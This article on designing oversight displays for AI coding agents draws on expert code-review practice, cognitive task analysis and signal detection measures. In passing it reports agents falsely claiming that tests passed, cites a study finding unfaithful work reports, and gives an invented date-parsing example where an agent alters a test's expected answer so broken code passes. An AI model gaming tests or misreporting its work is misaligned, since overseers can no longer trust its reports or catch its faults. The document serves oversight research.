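# Designing AI agent oversight displays from how expert reviewers check work

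## What is an oversight display, and how is its success measured?

An oversight display is the screen or tool through which a person monitors or reviews an AI agent's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) uses a definition for software work in which an agent plans and acts on its own to accomplish a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. Such an agent can read and edit files and run programs without anyone watching each step, so people learn about its work mostly from the display. One way to choose what the display shows is to study how skilled code reviewers, auditors and editors check work, and show what they look for. Another is to show signals from inside the AI model. Experiments can test which approach helps people catch more of an agent's errors, but the answer depends a good deal on how the experimenters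 measure success.

A club wants a billing function that adds up a member's charges and treats approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. A coding agent writes the function, runs tests that compare its output for known inputs with the expected results, and reports that they all pass. A developer must then accept the change or send it back. The report is true, but the function ignores refunds when it should subtract them, and no test includes a refund.

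In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted this fault in one task of a programming experiment, where the code also passed the checks. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the fault, nor would a sensible-sounding test with a cancelled charge. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero.

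On most shared projects, the change would reach the developer as a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review. Its main content is the diff, the list of lines added and removed. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 56% of respondents inspected diffs when they reviewed agents' code, and 38% relied on automated tests. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out in *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) that conventional review shows only the diff and the agent's own description of it. This leaves out the agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its written reasoning, actions and tool results. In the billing example, the developer could spot the faulty line in the diff, but the record of which tests the agent ran, and on what inputs, is in the trajectory.

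Review after the fact is only one form of oversight. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also set limits before the agent started, planned with it and watched it run. Errors are easiest to count in review after the fact, though, because the reviewer gives a yes-or-no verdict on a finished output.

### Three kinds of content

A display can carry evidence about the work, the record of what the agent did, or model internals.

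Evidence about the work is whatever a reviewer can check in the product itself, such as the diff, the running program, the source document for a quoted figure, or a test that the reviewer runs after the agent's last edit. In the billing case, a balance that fails to return to zero would be decisive, regardless of what the agent had written about its own work.

The record is the trajectory, in full or in summary, together with the agent's closing report. Its parts are not equally reliable, because tool outputs come from the programs the agent ran, while statements about those outputs come from the model and may contradict them. *AgentLens* (2026) includes reviews of agents that reported passing tests when the tool output showed failures. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that 162 of 435 work reports contained at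 least one false or unsupported claim. Genuine tool output can also mislead if it concerns something other than what the agent is reporting on. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which an agent sent off a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had checked an older version of the code, and the new one had not started.

The record also includes written chain of thought, the reasoning that many models set down before they act. This reasoning is text that the model produced, and Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, caution that AI-generated explanations may not match the model's underlying process. Estes and colleagues would have a display label such reasoning as the agent's explanation and keep it separate from observed fact. A written statement of confidence, such as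 "I am 90% sure this is correct", should have the same label.

Model internals are quantities that software reads from inside the model. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each position it computes a probability for every candidate token. A display could shade the lines of code where the chosen tokens had low probability. Attributions are scores that estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes, and researchers can train a small classifier to turn them into, for example, a warning score. None of these quantities is specifically about refunds. Low probabilities on the line that totals the charges might draw the developer's attention to the right place, but the model could equally have given high probability to every token of the wrong formula.

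### Two starting points for design

A designer can decide what to put on an oversight display by starting with what the reviewer needs to know. Before accepting the billing function, for example, a careful developer would want to know whether any test covered refunds, and whether the agent had written that test itself. Each of these is an information need, something a reviewer must find out before deciding whether to accept a piece of work. A needs-based display answers such questions. Designers can collect the questions through cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what experts notice, ask and decide, or through a less formal method. Estes and colleagues, for instance, took their questions from earlier studies of code review. They propose a short summary beside the diff, in which every item cites the trajectory step it came from.

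The starting point affects the display even when the underlying material is the same. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues sketched several ways of summarising a web-browsing agent's trajectories. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps in the order it took them. Another was a checklist, arranged in the order someone might doubt the result, of what had to be true for the answer to be right, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

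A designer can also begin with the model. An internals-based display shows a signal that the model already produces, such as token probabilities. One advantage is that the signal does not depend on the agent's account of its own work, so a false claim in the closing report does not change it. Collecting token probabilities also adds almost no overhead, and they exist for every line, including lines that no expert would have thought to question. The difficulty is deciding what a reviewer should do when, for example, a variable name has a probability of 0.3.

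Expert reviewers formed their questions while checking other people's work, and even an excellent question may be impossible to answer from what an agent left behind.

A designer can use both. For example, a checklist built from reviewers' questions could flag the items where the model's probabilities were low. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites work that aligned a model's explanations with its internal confidence, which narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. Users of such a system read ordinary sentences, but how certain those sentences sound depends on the model's internal confidence. Combinations like this may well be the practical choice, but they make it harder to tell which part caused an improvement, so an experiment also has to test each part separately.

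### Counting caught errors

In ordinary use nobody knows how many faults reviewers missed, so it is hard to tell whether a display works. Researchers therefore deliberately add faults, called planted errors, to the material. Dissanayake and colleagues gave every participant some correct code, some code with a silent defect that passed the checks, and some with a defect that made the checks fail. Because the researchers knew which code was which, they could score each decision.

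Such a design yields four measures. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects or flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects or flags. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the reviewer judges correctly. Overreliance means accepting a faulty output, so in a plain accept-or-reject task its rate is 100% minus the catch rate.

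Studies differ in what they count as catching a defect. Dissanayake and colleagues required participants to identify the defect and repair it, not just reject the work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI models as overseers. They also recorded whether an overseer that rejected an output named the requirement the output had violated, because a generally suspicious overseer will reject some faulty work by accident.

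A reviewer can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Suppose an agent delivers 100 outputs, 20 of them faulty. A reviewer who approves everything catches no faults but is still 80% accurate, because 80 of the outputs are sound. A second reviewer catches 60% of the faults and raises false alarms on 10% of the sound outputs. This reviewer correctly judges 12 faulty outputs and 72 sound ones, for an accuracy of 84%, only four points higher than that of the reviewer who caught nothing.

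Suppose the second reviewer gets a new display that raises the catch rate to 80% and the false alarm rate to 25%. The reviewer now catches 16 faults, four more than before, but accuracy falls to 76%, which is lower than the score for approving everything. Whether the display is a success therefore depends on whether it is judged by catches or by accuracy.

Signal detection theory, a body of work on how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a way to sort this out. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI. It separates how well people can detect errors from how inclined they are to report one on given evidence. Imagine that each output leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Sound outputs produce a bell curve of suspicion, and faulty ones produce a second bell curve further along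 the scale. The reviewer draws a line somewhere and rejects whatever falls beyond it. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.25 for 60% and about −1.28 for 10%. With the old display, d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. With the new one, it is 0.84 + 0.67, also about 1.5. The reviewer is no better at telling good work from bad, only stricter, and a memo asking for stricter reviews might have had the same effect.

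| Reviewer | Faults caught (of 20) | Sound outputs rejected (of 80) | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | not defined |
| Old display | 12 | 8 | 84% | 1.5 |
| New display | 16 | 20 | 76% | 1.5 |
| A display that improves discrimination | 16 | 8 | 88% | 2.1 |

The criterion c measures the position of the line. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compute it as −0.5 × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. A lower c means the reviewer rejects more readily, and in the example it drops from about 0.5 to just below zero. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment with 290 participants, designs that included an AI recommendation also changed how much evidence people required, with no significant difference in accuracy or d′.

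Making reviewers more suspicious may still be worthwhile. The new display leads to four extra catches and twelve extra false alarms, so it helps overall whenever missing a fault is more than three times as bad as wrongly rejecting an output. That could easily be true for a billing system, but probably not for a draft newsletter. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule that reviewers should require stronger evidence before rejecting when faults are rarer or when a false alarm is worse relative to a miss. On that account, overreliance means requiring more evidence before rejecting than the stakes justify. The definition used above also covers reviewers who accept faulty work because nothing on the screen made it look different from sound work. In that case, getting them to reject more readily would add many false alarms for each extra fault caught.

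Another defect of accuracy is that it depends on how many faults the experimenter planted. Suppose half of the 100 outputs had been faulty, a common arrangement that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used in their controlled study. The same two pairs of rates would then give 75% accuracy with the old display and 77.5% with the new one. The new display would look like a modest improvement, even though the reviewer behaves the same way with each display as in the first case. Agents whose work is mostly sound are closer to the first case.

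Discrimination is the better measure, but it needs more data than many studies collect. Rates of 0% or 100% make z infinite, and they are common when each person sees only a few faults. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant two silent defects, so a single person's catch rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of faulty outputs, and does the same for false alarms and sound outputs. In the example, this gives the reviewer who approves everything a d′ of about 0.5 instead of the true value of zero, only because there are four times as many sound outputs as faulty ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore recommends estimating d′ across several items. When a study is too small for that, reporting the catch rate and the false alarm rate together is more informative than reporting either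 accuracy or a d′ computed from a handful of decisions.

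## How does cognitive task analysis turn expert checking into display requirements?

Experts leave a lot out when they describe their own work, so asking skilled reviewers what they look for gives an incomplete answer. Much of what they do has become automatic, and they do not think to mention it. Manuals leave things out too. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a useful rule that a formal operating procedure would be unlikely to include. A weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by looking toward downtown and counting the floors she could see above the ground. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not be taking off until after lunch.

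It is hard to say how much experts omit. *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson, 2025) reports that experts leave out up to 40–70% of key steps or cues when they teach novices without cognitive task analysis. The citation for this claim is blank, however, so the figure is at best a rough indication. Calculating such a percentage also requires a complete list of steps. If researchers build the list by pooling several experts' accounts, it lacks anything all the experts forgot, and the percentage is too low.

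Cognitive task analysis is meant to capture what a plain description of the work would miss. Analysts mostly ask experts about particular cases instead of the work in general. They then compare several experts' answers and, where they can, watch them work.

### Reconstructing a real case

The critical decision method is an interview about one difficult case that the expert handled personally. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s during a US Army project with fire commanders, according to *Critical Decision Method* on Klein's website. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) presents it as an extension of the 1954 critical incident technique, with added questions about cues and about what makes a case typical. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes the use of the critical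 decision method with programmers who were expert at debugging complex systems.

An invented case shows how the interview works. A company imports invoices from British suppliers, who write the day first. A new American supplier writes the month first, so the program misreads that supplier's dates. A coding agent tries to fix this by making the function that interprets dates read every date month first. One existing test expects 03/04/2026 to mean 3 April, and it now fails. The agent changes the expected answer to 4 March and reports that all 48 tests pass. The report is true, but the reviewer doubts that it means much and sends the change back.

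*Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2020) divides the interview into four passes through the same story. In the first, the reviewer briefly tells the whole story. In the second, she and the analyst build a timeline and mark each point where she made a decision or came to see the situation differently. The timeline might show that she read the agent's report, opened the diff, stopped at the test file, ran the old test on the new code and then rejected the change.

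In the third pass, the interviewer returns to those points and asks detailed questions, such as what the reviewer noticed in the test file and what she had expected to find there. She explains that a fix like this one usually adds a test and leaves the old ones alone, so a changed expected answer in an old test stood out.

In the fourth pass, the analyst changes the facts and asks whether the reviewer would have trusted the agent if it had left the old tests alone and added one for the American supplier. She says that would depend on the date in the new test. The date 12/25/2026 has only one possible reading because there is no 25th month. Many programs try the other order when a date makes no sense, so a test with that date could pass without any fix. She had not mentioned this check in the first three passes and might never have mentioned it if asked generally how she reviews code.

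The questions about cues and expectations reflect Klein's recognition-primed decision model. In this model, an experienced person recognises a situation as one of a familiar kind, rather than listing options and comparing their merits. This gives them a sense of which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what action usually works. They imagine carrying out the action and, if nothing seems likely to go wrong, do it. When events violate their expectations, they reconsider what kind of situation it is. Here the reviewer first recognised a "routine parsing fix", so she expected unchanged tests, and the altered answer made her reconsider.

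If experts mainly recognise situations, a good display should make the telling cues easy to see, along with any departure from what is normal for that kind of change. If they mainly compared options, it might instead list reasons for and against approval. Researchers have since described code review in terms similar to this recognition model. The model explains how experienced people decide, but they can still be wrong. A reviewer who recognises a change as routine may approve it because nothing on the screen contradicts that impression.

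Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, point out that expertise often shows only in rare problems that textbook knowledge does not cover. This is a good reason to ask reviewers about hard cases, but they can describe only the errors they caught and the missed errors that later came to light, not the errors that nobody ever found. An oversight display based only on errors that reviewers caught may draw attention to faults that good reviewers would have caught anyway. Reviewers who know that a change was faulty may also remember the warning signs as clearer than they were.

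### Covering the whole task

*Applied cognitive task analysis* is a set of shorter interviews that cover more of the job. Militello, Hutton and colleagues developed it for US Navy course designers, who had little time and no special training in studying expertise (*Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, 1997).

The analyst starts with a task diagram. The expert breaks the job into three to six steps and says which require the most judgment. For a code reviewer, the steps might be reading the request, reading the agent's report, inspecting the diff, checking the tests and deciding. If she chooses checking the tests, later interviews concentrate on that step.

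The next step is the knowledge audit, which covers known differences between experts and novices. For example, experts notice when something unusual happens and when something expected doesn't. For each skill, the analyst asks for a real example, the cues and strategies the expert used, and why a beginner would find it hard. The question about equipment is particularly relevant to agent oversight. Experts know that their equipment, which for a code reviewer includes the green tick beside a test run, can mislead them, whereas novices usually trust it.

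In the simulation interview, the analyst presents a challenging scenario and asks the expert to identify the main events and decisions in it. For each one, the expert explains what they would do, what they think is happening, which cues suggest this, and what mistakes an inexperienced person might make. Militello and colleagues found that realism mattered surprisingly little and that a paper exercise could be enough. Several experts can work through the same scenario, so the analyst can compare their answers. For example, an analyst could give five reviewers the date-parsing change and see who stops at the test file. Because the analyst chooses the case, it can contain a fault that some of them miss, which partly solves the problem with stories about catches.

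A cognitive demands table then combines the interviews. Its usual columns are the difficult part of the task, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use. One row from the firefighting interviews covers finding victims in a burning building. Firefighters' own breathing is loud inside their apparatus, and novices sometimes mistake it for a victim's. Experienced firefighters and their partners therefore stop, hold their breath and listen. The column explaining why the task is difficult may be the most useful to a display designer, because it shows whether a cue is missing or is present but hard to distinguish from noise, and these problems need different solutions.

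Interviews still depend on what people can put into words afterwards. In a think-aloud protocol, the reviewer says what she is thinking while she reviews a change. This captures the order of her checks and small details she would forget by the next day. It also covers the changes she wrongly approves. She will still leave out some steps she does automatically, so recording the screen also helps.

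To turn the recording into data, Dominguez and colleagues recommend cutting the transcript into excerpts, typically of one to three sentences, and giving each a code such as "asks who wrote a test". Two or three analysts independently code the same 20 to 50 excerpts, discuss where they differ and revise the code definitions. After coding everything, they measure their agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance matches.

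### Starting from goals or constraints

In *goal-directed task analysis*, the analyst identifies the reviewer's goals, then the decisions each goal requires, phrased as questions, and finally the information needed for each decision. In the invoice case, one goal is to accept only changes that leave existing suppliers' invoices correct, and one decision is "Does this fix change how we read British dates?"

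The analyst sorts the information into three levels. The first is what the reviewer must perceive, such as the altered answer in the old test. The second is what that change means, in this case that British dates now come out wrong. The third is what will happen next if she approves, such as payments going out on the wrong day. Dominguez and colleagues advise listing this information without referring to any particular technology or to how the reviewer would get it. The list may therefore include things that no existing tool can supply. It can also cover parts of the job that nobody mentioned in their stories.

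These methods describe how people work or what they are trying to achieve. *Cognitive work analysis*, which Jens Rasmussen and colleagues began developing in Denmark in the 1980s, instead maps the constraints that apply however the work is done. Its best-known tool is a grid that runs from the system's overall purpose to its physical parts on one side, and from the whole system to its components on the other. Further analyses cover tasks, possible strategies, the division of work and the skills people need.

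In the invoice case, such an analysis would show that "03/04/2026" is ambiguous unless the program also has the supplier's date convention. This is true even if no reviewer has ever thought to check the convention, so a display based on the analysis might show the supplier's country beside each date in the tests. The main attraction of the approach is that it does not depend on current practice, which may be poor or may only reflect what current tools show. Cognitive work analysis does not include a method for collecting the underlying facts, however, so analysts still need interviews, documents or observation. It is also the basis of ecological interface design, which has been tested in trials outside AI.

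### From an incident to a display element

The findings from any of these methods still have to be turned into a display. Dominguez and colleagues suggest first collecting them in a decision requirements table, which lists each important decision with its difficulties, the cues people use, their current strategy and possible design solutions. The table below follows the date-parsing case through to a test of the display.

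| Step | In the date-parsing case | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | The reviewer rejects a fix although all 48 tests pass. | Data: her account, checked against the pull request |
| Cue | The diff changes the expected answer in an existing test. | Data: her interview and the diff itself |
| Question | Did the agent correct a wrong test, or change a correct one to suit faulty code? | Mostly data: she asked it, but the analyst chose the wording |
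| Information required | The old and new answers, the agent's reason for the change, and the old test's result on the new code | Partly judgment: she used the answers and the result, and the analyst added the reason |
| Display element | A line under the test results: "1 existing test changed. The original version fails on the new code." | The designer's judgment |
| Test of the element | Reviewers judge sound and faulty changes with and without the line. | Judgment in choosing the cases, then data |

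The written requirement might read, "The display shall list every existing test whose expected answer the agent changed, with the result of running the original test on the new code." This is precise enough for a programmer to build and for someone else to check. But it goes beyond the interview, because the reviewer ran the old test herself and nothing she said shows that the display should do it for her. Another designer could use the same interview to justify a button that runs the test, a coloured mark in the diff, or a rule that stops agents from editing old tests.

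One incident also cannot show how often the problem arises. If four reviewers describe 20 difficult cases between them and only one involves an altered test, the display line about altered tests may not deserve a prominent place. Counting how often each decision appears in the interviews gives some guidance, but the count depends on which cases people chose to describe, and a rare fault may still do serious harm.

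The choice of test cases matters as much as the choice of display. Some of the planted errors should be faults that the agent hid by altering a test. Other cases should be sound changes in which the agent was right to alter a test, perhaps because the company had adopted a new date format. Without these, the line would look successful even if reviewers rejected every change shown with it. A third group should contain faults that involve no altered tests, since reviewers may come to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that a change is sound.

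### How many experts, and at what cost?

Militello and colleagues generally recommend interviewing three to five experts, and Dominguez and colleagues suggest at least three or four for the knowledge audit and simulation interview. These numbers are small because the aim is to find out what kinds of cues and questions exist, not to estimate what share of reviewers use each one. Most of the time is spent after the interviews, based on the times Dominguez and colleagues give.

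| Method | Starting point | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision method | A hard case the expert remembers | 90–120 minutes or more per interview |
| Task diagram | An outline of the job | 30–60 minutes per interview |
| Knowledge audit | Known differences between experts and novices | 60–120 minutes per interview |
| Simulation interview | A case the analyst chooses | 60–120 minutes per interview |
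| Decision requirements table | Completed interviews | 1–2 weeks for a full-time team |
| Goal-directed task analysis | The user's goals | About a month |
| Cognitive work analysis | The constraints on the work | Three months to a year, with several researchers |

Transcribing one hour of speech by hand takes four to six hours, so two-hour interviews with four reviewers would need 32 to 48 hours of typing. Software can now do most of the transcription, but letting AI conduct the interviews as well seems riskier. Johnson reports a 2025 experiment in which AI-led interviews took 10 minutes instead of 35 but missed about 20–30% of the concepts that human interviewers drew out. On average, 19–32% of the AI-generated content was material the expert had never mentioned.

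Some evidence suggests that people can learn the shorter methods quickly. Militello and colleagues trained graduate students in a six-hour workshop, then had them interview fire commanders or naval electronic warfare technicians, who assess threats from the signals they pick up. Of the items in the students' cognitive demands tables, 93% concerned thinking skills and not just facts or procedures. Experts judged that, on average, at least 90% of the information was something only experienced people would know.

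This is less impressive when compared with the results of a second group of students, who did not learn the interview methods and could question the experts however they liked. Militello and colleagues found few differences between the two groups' results. Both groups were small, with only 11 students using the new methods, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The comparison group had also attended a two-hour introduction that explained the cognitive demands table, and some of its members may have planned their questions around it. Much of the methods' value may come from knowing to ask about difficulties, errors and cues, and little from the exact procedure.

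The same study shows why one expert is not enough. Two electronic warfare instructors, who had served on different types of ship and taught different courses, rated the students' proposed changes to a training manual and agreed on a change's importance only 34% of the time. A reviewer who works on payment systems and one who works on web pages might disagree just as much about what belongs on an oversight display, and averaging their answers could produce a screen that suits neither.

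Choosing the experts is also difficult. Klein and MacGregor warn that seniority does not reliably indicate skill and that the best people are often too busy to take part. Hoffman recommends combining several kinds of evidence, such as career history, colleagues' ratings and measured performance. For reviewers, measured performance matters most, because a long record of approvals does not reveal missed faults. A sensible first step would be to give candidates work with planted errors and interview those who catch the most without rejecting sound work.

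Watching experts work helps reveal steps that even good experts leave out when they describe it. For example, an analyst can ask why a reviewer scrolled back to an earlier file, which the reviewer may not have noticed doing. Dominguez and colleagues also advise interviewing people with their usual software in front of them, because they are likely to remember more.

### An analysis that led to requirements for AI

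In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues used the critical decision method to work out what AI tools for intelligence analysts should do. They interviewed seven analysts from the UK Ministry of Defence but excluded one whose role was too different. The other six worked on subjects such as cyber threats, maritime activity and terrorist groups. Each described a memorable piece of analysis from start to finish.

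One researcher sorted the analysts' statements into themes, using an existing model of how criminal intelligence analysts reach conclusions. Each analyst then received a diagram of their own account and could correct it. The researchers then merged the six diagrams and noted, for each theme, where analysts relied on expertise and where they gained it. Having one person do the coding kept it consistent, but nobody checked whether a second person would have found the same themes.

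The recognition-primed model fitted the early part of the work well. Analysts picked up cues, such as a change from the usual pattern of events, and formed expectations about what the customer already knew and would find interesting. Later they tested their conclusions by arguing with colleagues. Hepenstal and colleagues concluded from this that an AI system should show analysts the lines of inquiry it has explored and the arguments it has used, not just its result, so that analysts can challenge them or suggest others.

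The analysts had learned what normal looked like by reading incoming reports. Software that extracted names and places from the reports straight into a database would save them a lot of reading, but without that knowledge they would be less able to spot anything unusual. Hepenstal and colleagues therefore proposed, as another requirement, that such a tool present the data visually in a way that still teaches analysts what is normal. A similar worry applies to summaries that spare code reviewers from reading the diff.

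The interviews support the claim that analysts learn from reading reports, but they do not show that a visual display would teach them as much. The researchers judged that it would, and they left the design and development of such systems to future work.

### Asking users to design the display

Co-design is a more direct approach, in which future users help design the display. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 people with experience grading in computer science or psychology. The participants, in four groups of three, first oversaw an AI system that had graded students' tests. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. The groups then discussed what they had needed and made paper mock-ups of a better interface.

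Most participants began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this ineffective and frustrating, and one complained that "you still had to read everything". Another knew the task was to oversee the AI, but the layout looked like an ordinary exam and brought back old grading habits. After discussing it, the groups preferred to check selected cases, such as answers with no points or full points, unusual answers, and students who had narrowly failed.

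Their mock-ups followed from this. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers. Two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests to discourage people from grading everything again. Three groups wanted to see how confident the AI was, and one participant would "start with the things that AI has the lowest confidence in". So users who can ask for anything may ask for something an internals-based display could supply.

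Workshop participants also asked for features with no obvious connection to catching errors. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny answers, and another added a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. Such features may help, since bored reviewers may stop paying attention, and Faas and colleagues were studying motivation as well as effectiveness. But a workshop request is only evidence of what people want, while the critical decision method ties each item to a case in which somebody used the information. Neither approach shows that the resulting display raises the catch rate, which the workshops did not measure.

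The participants were experienced graders who had little or no experience of using AI for grading, and their first instinct was to grade the work themselves again. Designers of agent displays will probably face the same problem, because few people have spent years overseeing agents. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) identified a related gap in how engineers write requirements. Existing methods mostly assume that software behaves the same way every time, but a machine learning system can fail on inputs only slightly different from its training data, so people have new checks to make.

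In some newer methods, analysts ask directly about future systems. In the human-machine teaming knowledge audit that Dominguez and colleagues describe, the analyst explains the planned system, then asks where current automation falls short, what the person would need to predict about the new system, and how that system should direct their attention. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, reports combining cognitive task analysis with other engineering methods to design for military and space systems with advanced automation. An answer about an imagined system is weaker evidence than a memory of a real case, so designers who rely on such answers have more reason to test a prototype with planted errors before building the full display.

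## What do skilled code reviewers look for?

*Code Review as Decision-Making* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) studied 10 developers at a multinational software company as they carried out 34 real reviews. One researcher sat beside the developers and asked them to think aloud and explain their work as they would to a new colleague. The developers had between one and 17 years of code review experience, so not all were experts. The reviews lasted 19 minutes on average, and the longest took 75.

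The researchers split the transcripts into 1,159 segments, each about a paragraph long. For each segment, they worked out the question the reviewer was trying to answer, even if the reviewer never asked it aloud. They then grouped the questions into seven themes. Three themes, covering 27% of the segments, are about getting oriented, and the other four, covering 73%, are about analysing the change.

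### Purpose before code

A review begins with *selecting a review task*. One developer asked whether a colleague was waiting for them specifically or whether someone else could do the review. *Understanding context* comes next and includes asking who wrote the change and what the author has been working on. The last orientation theme is *understanding rationale*, or as one reviewer put it, "what are we trying to solve here, really?"

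The reviewer then moves back and forth between the four analytical themes:

- *Understanding implementation:* What does this database lookup do? The reviewer opened the code in an editor to find out.
- *Assessing implementation:* Is it safe for code that runs in the user's browser to import something from a server project?
- *Assessing change:* What are the risks if this goes wrong? Could it flood the issue tracker with tickets?
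- *Selecting next action:* Should I comment on this direct database connection, or does the project already do the same thing elsewhere?

Assessing and understanding the implementation were the most common themes, with 315 and 297 segments, followed by selecting the next action with 179. Only about 5% of all segments were about assessing the change as a whole. This may be partly because the tool's main view is the diff, which draws attention to individual lines.

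Gullstrand Heander and colleagues use Klein's recognition-primed decision model to explain the two phases. Reviewers form expectations during orientation and compare the code with them during analysis. They may also imagine how the author would react to a comment and what would happen after release. If the code doesn't match their expectations, they look for more information, write a comment or vote against the change. For example, one reviewer expected a database to refuse to register the same activity twice, and could not see why the program didn't crash.

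The evidence is stronger for the order of the questions than for the recognition model. On average, orientation questions came 20–30% of the way through a review and analytical questions 50–60%, and reviewers rarely went back to earlier themes. Some of that order is unavoidable, since nobody can ask about a change's purpose before choosing which change to review. The order also doesn't show whether reviewers recognised a familiar situation or weighed several options. A designer can still use it by showing the purpose of a change before the code.

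A second study found much the same order among reviewers with stronger credentials. Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched 10 experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews of real changes. Colleagues had recommended most of these reviewers as especially good. In 23 of the reviews, the reviewer began by gathering context, and in the other two the reviewer already had it.

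These reviewers often formed a picture of the change before reading it. One read a title about counting "lazy loads", which are delayed requests for data, and correctly guessed that the code would count them per request and write the total to a log. Such expectations save time, but they can also lead a reviewer to stop early. Another reviewer approved a change because it was "pretty much what I expected to see".

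### Seven information needs

Observers can follow only a few reviewers at a time, but review tools keep every written question. In *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018) studied 900 discussion threads that began with a reviewer's question, taken from the large open-source projects OpenStack, Android and Qt. They grouped the questions without preset categories and identified seven information needs. A second researcher independently classified all 900 threads and agreed with the first on 98% of them.

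The examples below paraphrase questions from the threads. The last column also draws on interviews with reviewers.

| The reviewer needs to know | Example | Where the answer usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Whether another solution would work | Could this code move out of the loop, since the owner is always an administrator? | The author, who often just makes the change |
| Whether they have understood correctly | Is this heading meant to be empty, or does it tell readers that these are C++ classes? | The author, in writing or in person |
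| The rationale | Why did you replace this code, and where was it failing? | The change description or a linked issue, then the author |
| The code context | When would this condition be false but not undefined? | Other files, documentation, tests or the author |
| Whether the change is necessary | Is this needed? | The author |
| Who has the right expertise | Can either of two named colleagues think of a fix before the release? | Another reviewer |
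| Whether to split the change | This looks unrelated, so should it be a separate commit? | The author, who can explain the connection |

Questions about alternative solutions were by far the most common, followed by questions about correct understanding and rationale. Questions about splitting a change were the least common. Giving each item display space in proportion to these counts would be a mistake for two reasons.

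First, the counts show how often reviewers had to ask for information in writing, not how often they needed it. A reviewer who finds the reason for a change in a linked issue doesn't need to ask. Three reviewers at a software consultancy told Pascarella and colleagues that they rarely wrote questions to check their understanding, because they could walk over to the author's desk. The open-source developers the researchers interviewed considered splitting changes very important, even though it came last in the count.

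Second, some of the questions are really requests. "Could this code move out of the loop?" is a polite way to suggest moving it, and the subgroups under alternative solutions include "suggest changes" and "request actions". Authors often followed the suggestion without replying. So the most common item on the list may reflect what reviewers want the author to do more than what they need to find out.

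### What reviewers cannot get from the diff

Tao, Dang and colleagues (2012), in *How Do Software Engineers Understand Code Changes?*, surveyed 180 developers, testers and program managers at Microsoft. Respondents rated 15 possible needs, drawn from research papers, from 0 to 3 for importance and again for difficulty. The survey covered understanding code changes in general, but reviewing other people's changes was the most common reason for doing so.

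Respondents rated rationale as the most important need, but one of the easiest to meet, with a difficulty of about 1. In follow-up interviews, 17 of 23 people said it was easy to meet because a good change description explains the reason. But some descriptions are inaccurate. One interviewee had received a change labelled "refactor code", which should mean tidying the code without altering what it does, but the change did much more. Tao and colleagues also cite an analysis of five open-source projects in which only 67% of changes had a message that accurately described them.

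The hardest question was whether other places needed a similar change, which the researchers call consistency. Knowing whether the change would break code elsewhere was the only need that scored above 2 for both importance and difficulty. Both questions are hard because the answers lie partly in code that the author did not change. In the invoice case, another file might contain a second copy of the date-reading function, and the diff would not list that file.

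Respondents tried to judge the risk by running tests and by tracing every piece of code that used the changed part, but they found neither satisfactory. Tests catch only what somebody thought to test, and a widely used function may have too many callers to check by hand. Several people wanted to click on a changed function in the diff and see where the program used it, as they already could in their programming software.

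Reviewers can often tell from the diff whether the new lines are readable or contain an obvious mistake. They can also suspect from it that part of a change is unnecessary or belongs in a separate pull request, although the pull request's author may have to confirm this. To learn the purpose of a change, reviewers look elsewhere. In the study by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, reviewers used the pull request's title and description in 21 of 25 reviews, the issue tracker in 11 and the earlier discussion in 10. In a fifth of the reviews, they also had to look at other pull requests.

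To find out whether the code works, reviewers look at continuous integration, the automatic builds and tests that run on each proposed change. In four of the 25 reviews, reviewers also ran the code themselves, for example to compare a function's output with what they expected or to try out a changed screen by hand.

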